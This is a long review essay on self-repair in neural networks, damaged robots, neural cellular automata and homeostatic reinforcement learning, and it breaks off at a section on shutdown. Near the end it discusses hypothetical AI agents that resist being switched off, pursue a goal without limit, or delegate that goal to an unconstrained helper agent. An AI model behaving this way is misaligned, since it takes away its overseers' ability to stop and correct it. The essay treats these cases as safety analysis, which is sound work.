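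The researcher Balaam rebuilt the experiment and found a second problem. Fewer of his robots recovered. He also generated random networks without evolving them, and almost 10% of those the same size as Di Paolo's approached the light.

If each new arrangement of weights has a 10% chance of working, then seven independent arrangements have a 52% chance of including at least one that works. A blind search could therefore find light-seeking about as often as Di Paolo's robots recovered it, though it would still need the link between behaviour and neural stability to make it stop there. I read the experiment as decent evidence that evolution can create such a link, but weak evidence that a network can use it to solve a difficult problem. A task that random networks almost never perform would be a much better test.

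### Networks that gradually stop learning

Units in deep learning networks can also saturate. Many networks use units that replace negative sums with zero. If a unit's weights drift until its sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the error, so training, which only changes weights that affect the error, leaves them as they are. The unit stays dead unless changes elsewhere in the network happen to make its sum positive for some input.

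A few dead units do little harm in a network that trains once and then stays fixed, but they can cause trouble in one that never stops training. Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks as it trains on one after another. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network can still learn new tasks but forgets old ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Lan and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, using 600 training images of each. The pairs were chosen at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. In a 2023 version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which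 is about the accuracy of a linear network, one with no hidden layers for learning useful features.

In another experiment, the network first learned five classes of image and then received five more at a time until it had 100. Its early training helped for a while, but by the end it was about 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes. The team also tested a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changed every two million steps. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the robot walked well at first and then got worse.

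Dead units only partly explained the problem. The weights also tended to grow, which makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. The units became less diverse too, so the layer provided fewer distinct features for learning the next task. Penalising large weights helped. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse in several tests, even though they usually improve learning on a single task.

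### Replacing a few units at a time

New networks learn well partly because their weights are random and small. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, keeps adding a little of that randomness. It trains the network in the normal way and also keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the unit's output and the *w*ᵢₖ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if it is often active and its outgoing weights are large. If its output is usually about 2 and its outgoing weights add up to 0.5, its score settles near 1. A dead unit's score falls to zero, however large its outgoing weights are.

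Every so often, the algorithm reinitialises the unit with the lowest score in a layer. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. Further training can then make the unit useful. Because a new unit starts with a score of zero, it would otherwise be the next to be replaced, so the algorithm protects it for a fixed number of updates.

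The replacement is very slow. In the 100-class experiment, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per unit per update, so roughly one unit was replaced every 200 updates. This was enough for the network to keep learning. The paper's claim that such methods maintain plasticity "indefinitely" is strong for experiments that ran for thousands of tasks, but there was no sign of the steep decline that ordinary training produced.

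Continual backpropagation and Ashby's homeostat both use random draws, but they are otherwise quite different. The homeostat redraws its settings only after a failure, while continual backpropagation has no limit that triggers a change. It keeps replacing units when the network is doing well and doesn't speed up when the network is doing badly, so in that respect it is closer to routine maintenance than to repair.

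A bad draw also does less harm than in the homeostat, since it produces only one useless unit, which the algorithm eventually replaces. The algorithm keeps the useful units, so progress accumulates.

However, the score measures only how much a unit influences the next layer, not whether that influence improves the network's answers. A unit that makes the answers worse can therefore have a high score, and the algorithm leaves ordinary training to correct it. Replacing units helps the network keep its ability to learn new skills, but doesn't restore skills it has forgotten.

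### Resets with a trigger

Other methods change connections only after something goes wrong. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal, Castro and Evci, 2023) introduces ReDo, which compares each unit's average activity with the average for its layer and, at regular intervals, reinitialises units that fall below a small fraction of that average. This is quite close to Di Paolo's scheme, since a unit's own inactivity triggers the change, but ReDo sets no upper limit on activity and gives the unit new random weights instead of adjusting them gradually.

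A fixed threshold can be wrong for a unit that rarely fires but is important when it does. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) uses each unit's own history instead. A unit that normally fires on one input in 1,000 can easily stay silent for 500 inputs, but if a unit that normally fires on every second input is silent for that long, it has almost certainly died.

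None of these triggers depends on how well the network is performing so, as in the one-neuron example, all the units can be active while the network gives poor answers. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to connect a network's self-regulation to its performance. Their network classifies handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower its learning rate. Recognising a digit correctly therefore helps the network regulate its own ability to learn. They found that this helped when the correct labels kept changing and the network had to unlearn old associations quickly. The designers still had to decide how each digit would affect the learning rate, just as evolution had to supply the link in Di Paolo's robots.

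### Larger networks and language models

Whether it is better to replace whole units or individual weights depends on the type of network. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare, Luo and Sutton, 2025) compared the two. Replacing weights worked better in small networks and in those with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range. In large networks without layer normalisation, the two methods worked equally well. The transformers used in language models normally include layer normalisation, so the original unit-by-unit version may not be the best one for them.

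There is some evidence that long training makes language models harder to adapt, although the cause looks different. Springer, Goyal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on more tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests.

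Their explanation is that longer training makes the model's existing abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights, so fine-tuning damages them more. The networks in the ImageNet experiment had the opposite problem, because further training made too few useful changes. Reviving dead units would address the second problem, but there is no obvious reason it would help with the first.

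## Robots and cellular automata that recover from damage

A damaged robot needs to recover with few experiments, because each one takes several seconds, wears out the motors and may break something else. Robots that relearned to walk purely by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests. The roboticist Josh Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't work that way, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

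Roboticists have reduced the number of tests in two ways. Some robots infer how their bodies have changed and plan around the damage. Others store many ways to move and test which of them still work. Both kinds compensate for a lost leg without regrowing it. The clearest examples of regrowth come from simulated grids of cells, in which each cell responds only to its neighbours.

### A robot that infers its own shape

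*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its control program started without a description of how the limbs fitted together and had to infer one.

The robot first makes a random movement and records how its body tilts. A program then creates 15 candidate models of the body, each a small physics simulation, and adjusts them until they roughly reproduce the recorded tilt. Next it looks for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, and the robot performs that movement. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate model and uses it to plan a gait.

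A test is more informative when the models disagree about its result. Suppose three models are left, and they predict tilts of 10°, 11° and 10° for one movement and −5°, 8° and 20° for another. Trying the first movement would do almost nothing to distinguish the models, while trying the second would produce strong evidence against at least two of them, whatever the result. Each trial therefore helps to choose the next, unlike in Ashby's homeostat, which searched blindly.

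The program found the right body plan in 13 of 30 runs, compared with only seven or eight when the robot chose its movements at random. The robot has no direct way to tell whether its model is right. Its best clue is how closely the 15 models agree, but this agreement correlated only moderately with their accuracy (0.43).

Bongard and colleagues picked the run with the most agreement and used its best model to plan 30 gaits. The real robot moved forward fairly consistently, though not exactly as predicted, probably because friction is hard to simulate. They then removed the lower part of one leg. Unexpected sensor readings restart the cycle of modelling and testing. After the damage, the program estimated the length of the shortened leg with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the two random methods, and the robot found a new way to walk.

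The second problem was much easier than the first because, after the damage, the program kept the arrangement of the limbs fixed and changed only their sizes. These models could not have represented a jammed motor. The robot also started from the best of 30 earlier models, so the experiment shows that recovery by self-modelling is possible, but not how often a robot with a single attempt would succeed.

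### Keeping the old model and learning where it fails

A robot may be able to recover from damage without identifying what broke. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) did not change the model of the undamaged robot, but had the program learn which of the model's predictions no longer held.

Suppose the model predicts that gait A will carry a six-legged robot 60 cm in three seconds and gait B will carry it 40 cm. On the damaged robot, A covers only 10 cm and B covers 37 cm. The gap between prediction and reality is 50 cm for A and 3 cm for B. If A relies on the right front leg and B keeps it in the air, other gaits that rely on that leg will probably also fall short of their predicted distances. The program learns this relationship from the pattern of each leg's contact with the ground, and uses it to estimate the gap for gaits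 that the robot hasn't tried.

The search can't cover every gait, because 24 settings with five values each give about 6 × 10¹⁶ gaits. T-Resilience evolves a population of 100 gaits for 1,000 generations in simulation. It favours gaits that are fast in the model, have a small estimated gap, and differ from the rest of the population. Every 40 generations, the robot tries one of them for three seconds, which makes 25 real tests. At the end, the program chooses the fastest simulated gait with an estimated gap of at most 10 cm.

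The team tested the robot separately with five kinds of damage: an unpowered leg, a shortened leg, a missing hind leg, a missing middle leg and two missing legs. A standard gait moved the undamaged robot 78 cm in three seconds, but at most 26 cm after any of this damage. The T-Resilience algorithm found gaits with median distances between 30 and 65 cm. Each run took about 20 minutes, including just over six minutes of tests on the physical robot.

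Koos and colleagues also tried their own version of Bongard's method. It took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait for the damaged robot. They ran each method only five times per condition, on a more complicated robot than Bongard's, so the result is not decisive evidence against self-modelling. Still, they offer a plausible explanation. Even an accurate model has small errors, and a program that searches the model for the fastest gait tends to find gaits that depend on those errors. Engineers call the resulting drop in performance on the real robot the reality gap.

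T-Resilience worked poorly when the robot lost a hind leg. The robot tipped over in about half of the tests, and the program ignored those tests, so it had little data to learn from. The gaits it found were not reliably better than those from a simple local search. The old model was too inaccurate after this damage, and Koos and colleagues suggest that a robot in this situation should update its model after all.

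### Searching before the damage happens

T-Resilience used most of its 20 minutes for computation after the robot was damaged. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) moved nearly all of that computation to before the damage.

A map groups the robot's gaits by the share of time that each of its six legs spends on the ground. Rounding each share to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait, each with one slot in the map. To fill the map, a program called MAP-Elites simulates 400 random gaits and stores each in its slot. It then repeatedly copies a stored gait, randomly changes some of its 36 settings and simulates the result. The new gait takes the matching slot if that slot is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, or about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

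Besides the fastest gait, the map keeps the best gait that hardly uses the left middle leg, even though an intact robot would never need it. An ordinary search would have kept only the fastest gait, which is no help if that gait depends on the leg that breaks.

When the robot's speed drops by more than a chosen amount, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. The result changes the predictions for similar gaits too. After one test, and ignoring a tiny allowance for measurement noise, the new prediction for gait *x* is

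$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,y)\,[\,r - P(y)\,]$$

where *P* is the speed in simulation, *y* is the gait the robot tested and *r* is its measured speed. The factor *k* is 1 for the tested gait itself and falls towards 0 for gaits that are less like it. With the paper's settings, *k* is 0.75 for a gait one step away on the map and 0.39 for a gait two steps away.

This invented example has four gaits that differ only in how much they use the broken leg. Speeds are in metres per second.

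| Gait | Time the broken leg spends on the ground | Speed in simulation | Prediction after testing A | Prediction after testing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 25% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 0% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| D | 75% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The robot tries A first and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.27 below the prediction. B and D are close to A, so their predictions fall by about 0.20. C is further away, so its prediction falls by only 0.11 and is now the highest. The robot then tries C and reaches 0.22. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait, so it stops after two trials. The full algorithm also gives a small bonus to gaits with uncertain predictions, which doesn't change the order in this example.

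The real robot had about 13,000 gaits to choose from. The next table gives its median speeds in metres per second with a standard hand-designed gait and with the gait it found.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
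| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot with one leg shortened by half walked as fast as an undamaged one using the standard gait. For the four types of unrepaired damage, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. About one run in 20 took more than 134 seconds, slightly over the "less than two minutes" in the paper's summary. The map was essential, since the researchers found no working gait when they searched the 36 settings directly with a standard version of the same method.

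Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They gave it 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints and ran each with 15 different maps. The arm got close enough to the bin in every run for 12 of the combinations. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs because the map did not contain the movements that would have worked, and a robot using this method can only recover with behaviours already produced in simulation.

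The trigger also doesn't detect repairs, because it starts a new search only when performance drops. If a mechanic fixed a limping robot's leg, the robot could keep limping on six good legs until someone started a new search.

### Recovering a sense of force

In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues restored a robot's ability to measure force, whereas the robots above recover a way of moving. They built a soft wrist from six plastic lattice cylinders that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. A camera inside the wrist measures how much it bends, and a neural network converts the bend into a force. Cutting a strut in a cylinder's lattice makes the cylinder softer. The same bend then corresponds to a smaller force, so the old conversion is wrong.

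Damage to a lattice is easy to describe because each strut is either whole or cut, and it hardly matters where along the strut the cut is. The team listed 54 possible cuts and burns for each cylinder. With at most three at a time, there are 26,290 possible conditions, too many to test one by one. Because the effects of separate cuts roughly add up, the researchers could train mainly on cylinders that were intact or had a single fault, though they still needed about six hours of recordings. By contrast, they say, a 2025 method from Skild AI for a four-legged robot with broken legs required modelling thousands of damage states.

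Their method, called LEAP, prepares 30 typical damage states *z*ᵢ before anything breaks. For a measured bend *p*, the network *W* predicts the force in each state, and LEAP combines the predictions:

$$\text{force} = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\, W(p, z_i)$$

After damage, only the weights *a*ᵢ change. The system records some bends and the true forces, then calculates the weights that make the combination fit best. For a single cylinder, this took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of recording, and reduced the squared error by 87% on average.

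In one test, a robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch. Before the damage, it stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the team burned one cylinder and cut another, the arm lost contact and failed before the end. With new weights, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

LEAP's main limitation is that it needs the correct answers while it adapts, either from a separate force sensor or from an object of known weight, and a robot alone in the field might have neither.

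Repairs also make the wrist's force sensing less accurate. After the researchers glued the cut struts of five cylinders back together, the cylinders' stiffness differed from the original by about 9%, with some stiffer and some softer. LEAP adapts to a repair as it does to any other change. The effect of repairs is a practical version of what Ashby saw with the glass fibre, when removing a disturbance upset a machine that had adapted to it.

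### Regrowth by local rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which determines how each cell changes based on its neighbours. Even a very simple one can show how a pattern can regrow without any cell storing the whole pattern.

In a row of cells, the leftmost is fixed at 1. At each step, every other cell becomes one more than the number on its left if that number is from 1 to 4, and otherwise becomes empty. The row grows into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and stops. If we erase the last three numbers, they come back in three steps. If we erase only the 3, the gap moves to the right and disappears, also in three steps.

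It's hard to write a rule like this by hand for a picture of a lizard. Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a small neural network to be the rule. Each cell stores 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one gives its opacity, which marks living cells, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so training can use them to pass information between cells. If *s*ᵢ is the list of numbers in cell *i*, one update is

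$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + f_\theta(\text{states of cell } i \text{ and its eight neighbours})$$

The network *f* has the same weights *θ* in every cell. At each step a random half of the cells update, so the pattern can't depend on the cells updating in sync. Any cell with no sufficiently opaque cell in its neighbourhood becomes empty.

Training starts with a single live cell, runs the rule for several dozen steps and compares the result with the target picture. It then works backwards through those steps to adjust the weights. The weights stay fixed after training, so all the repair happens in the cells' states, whereas the homeostat had to change its parameters.

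What an automaton can repair depends on how it was trained, and *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* compares three ways of doing it.

In the simplest version, training scores the picture only at the end of the growth period. If these automata keep running after that, some patterns grow out of control and others decay. A few stay almost stable or even regrow parts, but only by chance.

The next method also trains the automaton to maintain its picture, often by starting from pictures it has already grown. These automata often develop some ability to regrow missing parts without being trained to. This makes sense because keeping a picture stable means correcting small errors, and a small hole is a similar kind of error. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, did not set out to make his virtual butterflies regenerate, and that their regeneration was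 his first hint that the idea was promising.

The last method adds damage during training: the program erases part of some of the grown pictures and trains the automaton to restore them. This method produces regrowth most reliably. The simplest method trains the automaton to follow a path to the picture, the next makes the picture a stable state, and adding damage widens that state's basin of attraction.

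Enough damage can still push the pattern out of its basin of attraction. In *Show HN*, a 2026 forum thread about a high-resolution version by esychology, one visitor reported that five swipes of the eraser destroyed a picture of a cat. This is only an anecdote, but we would expect it from damage much larger than any in training.

Researchers have also used these automata to grow simulated soft robots. After losing part of their bodies, the robots regrew some of it and regained some of their ability to move. Unlike the simulated robots, a physical robot would need a supply of material to regrow lost parts.

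### False signals

If the second cell in the earlier row of numbers is stuck at 4, the third cell correctly changes to 5 and the cells after it become empty. The row is then three cells long instead of five. Every other cell is following the rule, so no cell can detect a fault. An erased cell would have come back within a few steps, but the stuck cell keeps the row short for as long as it remains.

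*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) reports the same weakness in trained automata. In one that recognises handwritten digits, the cells fill the strokes of a digit. Each cell sees only its neighbours, so the cells have to pass information along until they all give the same answer. The researchers trained a second rule to make the automaton classify every digit as an 8, and put it in a tenth of the cells. The other cells kept their original rule, so the altered cells could influence them only through the numbers that cells normally read from their neighbours.

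The attack worked, often even when only 1% of the cells were altered. Training it took only about 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original automaton needed. When the researchers removed the altered cells, most digits returned to the right answer, but some did not.

The lizard was harder to alter. When a tenth of its cells were changed to remove the tail, the tail sometimes vanished and sometimes only shrank, and in other cases the whole pattern became unstable. Changing a tenth of the cells did not turn the lizard red at all. Changing 60% did, but the result didn't last.

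The researchers suggest that the difference comes from what each automaton has to do. Adding a stroke at the top can turn a 1 into a 7, and the cells at the bottom then have to revise their answer using information from far away, because nothing near them has changed. The lizard's cells never need to become part of a different animal. If this is right, the digit automaton is easy to mislead because it is good at responding to real changes.

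The researchers attacked the lizard more effectively by slightly altering the state of every cell at every step. They multiplied each cell's 16 numbers by a fixed matrix, and with the right matrix the lizard lost its tail. The opposite change made the tail longer, but too large a change in that direction made the pattern grow without limit. When they stopped altering the tailless lizard's cells, its tail grew back at once.

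Erasing part of a pattern leaves correct information around the hole, which the automaton uses to fill the hole. A false signal corrupts that information and can keep corrupting it at every step. A test that only erases cells can therefore give a misleading impression of how robust an automaton is.

Robots can receive false signals without anyone attacking them. Cully's robot estimated its speed with a camera, and when it flipped over, the camera software could register a movement of several metres. The researchers counted any distance over two metres as zero so that the search for fast gaits would not reward falls. Koos and colleagues found that their simple local search sometimes chose gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience mostly avoided this problem because it favours gaits for which the measurement matches the model, so an impossibly good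 result counts against a gait.

### What fast recovery costs

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What happens after damage | Time | Damage it can't handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling (Bongard and colleagues) | A simulator that can represent different bodies | 16 movements, then planning | About 250 minutes in Koos and colleagues' version | Faults its models can't represent |
| T-Resilience (Koos and colleagues) | A model of the undamaged robot | 25 tests during a long simulated search | About 20 minutes | Damage that makes most of the model's predictions wrong |
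| Map of gaits (Cully and colleagues) | Two weeks of simulation | About 8 tests | About 1 minute | Damage for which the map holds no working gait |
| LEAP (Avtges and colleagues) | About six hours of recordings | Recording bends and true forces | 37 seconds for one cylinder | Changes that no mixture of its 30 predictions fits |
| Neural cellular automaton | Training on one picture, preferably with damage | Ordinary updates, with no search | Simulated steps | Very large erasures and persistent false signals |

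These times come from different machines and tasks, but the two six-legged robots are similar enough to compare. T-Resilience simulates about 100,000 gaits after every injury, while Cully's method simulates 40 million before the first injury and none afterward. The map saves about 19 minutes per injury, so the time saved would equal the two weeks of computing after roughly a thousand injuries. The map can still be worthwhile with fewer injuries, because the computing is done before the mission, when nobody is waiting for the robot, and every robot of the same design can use the same map.

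Preparation also limits what the robot can recover from, because the map helps only if one of its stored gaits still works. Self-modelling depends less on which gaits survive, and in principle it could find a movement that nobody had simulated, provided its simulator can represent the damage. It would make sense to use the map first and fall back on self-modelling if the map fails, much as Koos and colleagues propose for T-Resilience.

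All of the robots can recover only if a few essential parts still work. Cully's robot can lose two legs and walk again within a couple of minutes, but it needs its camera to measure how well a gait works and its computer to search for a new one. A cellular automaton has no such essential part, because every surviving cell contains the whole rule.

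## Agents rewarded for keeping quantities within limits

Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for bringing its internal quantities closer to their set points. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in total. The designer usually decides what earns reward, as Cully's team did when they decided that their damaged robot should walk fast. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed calculating the reward from the state of the agent's body.

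They used a quantity called drive, the distance between the body's state and its set point. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive:

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 5, and its drive is simply the difference between its energy and 5.

| Change in energy | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
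| 5 to 7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 to 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The same meal can therefore earn or lose reward, depending on how hungry the agent is. With several quantities *h*ᵢ and set points *h*ᵢ*, the general formula is

$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^m\right)^{1/n}$$

When *m* and *n* are both 2, this is ordinary distance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes how, when *m* is larger than *n* and both are above 1, food is worth more to a hungrier agent and the agent avoids gambles. For example, with *m* = 4 and *n* = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. Raising energy from 3 to 4 then gives a reward of 3, while raising it from 4 to 5 gives only 1. At an energy of 3, one certain unit of food gives a reward of 3, while an even chance of two units or none gives 2 on average.

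The reward also depends on the agent's other needs. If its water level is also 3 units too low, raising energy from 3 to 4 gives a reward of only about 0.8, while one unit of water gives about 4.2. The agent does better to drink first, even without an explicit rule about priorities.

### Why the rewards need discounting

Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for *γᵗ* of its face value, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for any *γ* between 0 and 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward is also the behaviour with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. A little algebra shows why. For an agent that runs indefinitely, with a drive that stays bounded,

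$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change *D*₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum on the right.

This argument fails without discounting, because all routes from the same starting point to the set point earn the same total reward, so the agent gains nothing by arriving sooner. With the simple version of drive and a set point of 5, the direct route 3, 4, 5, 5 earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The detour 3, 1, 3, 5 starts in the wrong direction but also earns −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. With *γ* = 0.9, the direct route earns 1.9 and the detour earns 1.42.

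The theorem identifies the best behaviour under this reward, but doesn't guarantee that a learning program will find it. It also concerns only the sum of deviations, regardless of whether any of them crosses a fatal limit. With little discounting and the simple drive, an agent prefers being 8 units off for one step to being 1 unit off for ten, even if 8 units would kill it. Squaring the deviations reverses this preference, so the designer has to choose the shape of the drive with the fatal limits in mind. Discounting also has a drawback, because with *γ* = 0.9 a deviation 50 steps away has about 0.5% of the weight of one now.

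### Acting before the deviation happens

An agent that adds up future deviations can respond before a deviation occurs, whereas a thermostat responds after the water has cooled. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin in which a bell sounds shortly before an animal gets cold. The simulated animal learned to shiver when the bell rang, which raised its temperature above the set point just before the cold lowered it.

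This works if the drive curves upwards. Suppose a 2° drop is coming. Doing nothing gives deviations of 0° and then 2°. If we square them and apply a discount factor of 0.9 to the second, the total is 3.6. Warming up by 1° beforehand gives deviations of 1° and 1°, for a total of 1.9.

An agent may also tolerate a larger deviation for a while to reduce deviation overall. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, in which a raised temperature helps the body fight an infection. A temporary departure from the set point therefore doesn't always mean that regulation has failed.

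### When the body that regulates is also the body that fails

The animal could still shiver when it was cold, but in many real systems, damage also affects the ability to recover. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, call a body "vulnerable" if its internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state.

In the most complex simulation, two agents move around a field and look for food. Their energy has a set point of 0 and falls by 0.001 per step, and each portion of food adds 0.1. Below −0.7 an agent can't move, and below −1 the run ends. Random accidents also leave an agent immobile at −0.7, on average once every 2,000 steps, with about 300 steps left before the run ends. An immobile agent can't recover alone, but its partner can bring it food and get it moving again, so the pair can repair itself.

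Whether the partner helps depends on the reward. Yoshida and Man first studied this in a simpler task, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent has all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

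They compared agents that could see the partner's energy with agents whose own drive included the partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Low energy adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food gives the first agent a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If the agents are coupled, so that the first agent's drive includes half of its partner's, passing the food also lowers the first agent's drive by 1.47. Without the coupling, passing the food only raises its expected drive.

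Trained agents that saw their partner's energy but weren't coupled to it rarely shared food, and their runs stayed short. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive for long periods. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food mainly when it was needed. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, report the same pattern in the moving-agent tasks. In one run, an agent fetched food for an immobilised partner and got it moving.

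I'm not surprised that the coupled agents helped, because the coupling more or less makes helping their goal. The result for the uncoupled agents is more useful, since it shows that giving an agent information about another's distress need not change what it does. In a further experiment, the agents had to infer their partner's energy from five visible numbers that represented an emotional expression. Each agent learned the code from its own expressions and applied it to its partner's. This relied on both agents having exactly the same code, which a robot and a person, for example, would not.

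These agents trained over many runs, with a restart after every failure. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews methods for agents that keep learning throughout a single uninterrupted run. It cites homeostatic rewards as a reason to study goals whose importance changes with the agent's state. It finds no system yet that balances and revises several such goals over such a run.

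### Aiming for a particular total

Some bounded goals concern a running total, such as earning exactly 5 points in a game. An agent that bases its actions only on the current position can't pursue this goal properly, because in the same position it may need to score if it has 3 points and stop if it has 5. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an extra number called stock. Without discounting, the stock starts at −5 and rises by 1 with each point, so the agent aims to finish with a stock of 0.

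The method predicts the whole distribution of possible totals for each action, so it can choose actions that keep the total close to the target. The average alone isn't enough to judge an agent by, because an agent that scores 0 half the time and 10 the other half averages 5 but never scores 5. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could finish with different scores depending on the stock it started with. Ordinary training would have taught it only to win by as much as possible.

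### Would bounded goals make AI safer?

A common worry about AI is that a system told to maximise one quantity will sacrifice everything else to it. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI systems should have goals of keeping quantities within limits. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of simple simulated worlds that test whether agents can avoid this problem by keeping quantities near a target, balancing several goals and sharing resources.

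His argument starts from organisms, which need enough food, water and warmth but are harmed by too much of any of these. If an agent's goals have the same form, increasing one quantity without limit makes the agent do worse at that goal. Having several goals adds a second restraint. Suppose we score an agent by the sum of its squared deviations from its targets, so that lower scores are better. Being off by 4 on one goal and 0 on another gives a score of 16, while being off by 2 on both gives 8. Reducing a deviation from 4 to 3 lowers the score by 7, but reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. The agent therefore gains most by working on whichever goal it has neglected, and it has little left to do once all its quantities are near their targets.

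Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept interruption more easily, and the equation for discounted reward partly supports this. The sum of deviations can never be negative, so an agent that starts with drive *D*₀ can't receive more than *D*₀ in total, however long it runs. If it is switched off, it loses at most *D*₀, and nothing if it is already at its set point. By comparison, with *γ* = 0.99, an agent that receives 1 point per step for as long as it runs loses 100 points when somebody switches it off.

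All of this depends on every goal being bounded. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives an agent internal variables with preferred ranges, and subtracts a penalty from its ordinary reward when they leave those ranges. If the ordinary reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Pihlakas accepts that some goals, such as earning money, have no natural upper limit, and wants each further gain on these to count for less.

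#### The agent that is never quite sure

Suppose an agent has to keep exactly 100 boxes in a warehouse. Even when all 100 are there, it can't be certain of the count or that nobody will steal any. If there is a 1% chance that the count is off by 10, the expected squared deviation is 1. Better locks might reduce it to 0.1, and guards to 0.01. Each improvement is smaller than the last but still greater than zero, so an agent that isn't penalized for effort could keep fortifying the warehouse forever.

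Giving the agent a range instead of an exact target doesn't help, because the agent can still reduce the chance of leaving the range. Penalizing effort helps more, since the agent in this example can gain at most 1 from all further precautions and should stop when the penalty for them exceeds that. However, the agent might build a second agent with the same goal but no effort penalty, and leave it to fortify the warehouse. Having other goals might not prevent this, because the first agent could pursue them while the second worked on the warehouse.

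Pihlakas replies that the first agent should remain responsible for whatever its helpers do, so their side effects have to count against its own goals. He also points out that a request for 100 boxes rarely means that there must be 100 boxes forever, since somebody probably wants to collect them. He considers bounded goals necessary for safety but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. I think this last reply concedes the main point. An agent that counted all its helpers' side effects would be safer, but the designer would have to build in that concern separately, because bounding the other goals doesn't provide it.

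#### The agent that expects to be switched off

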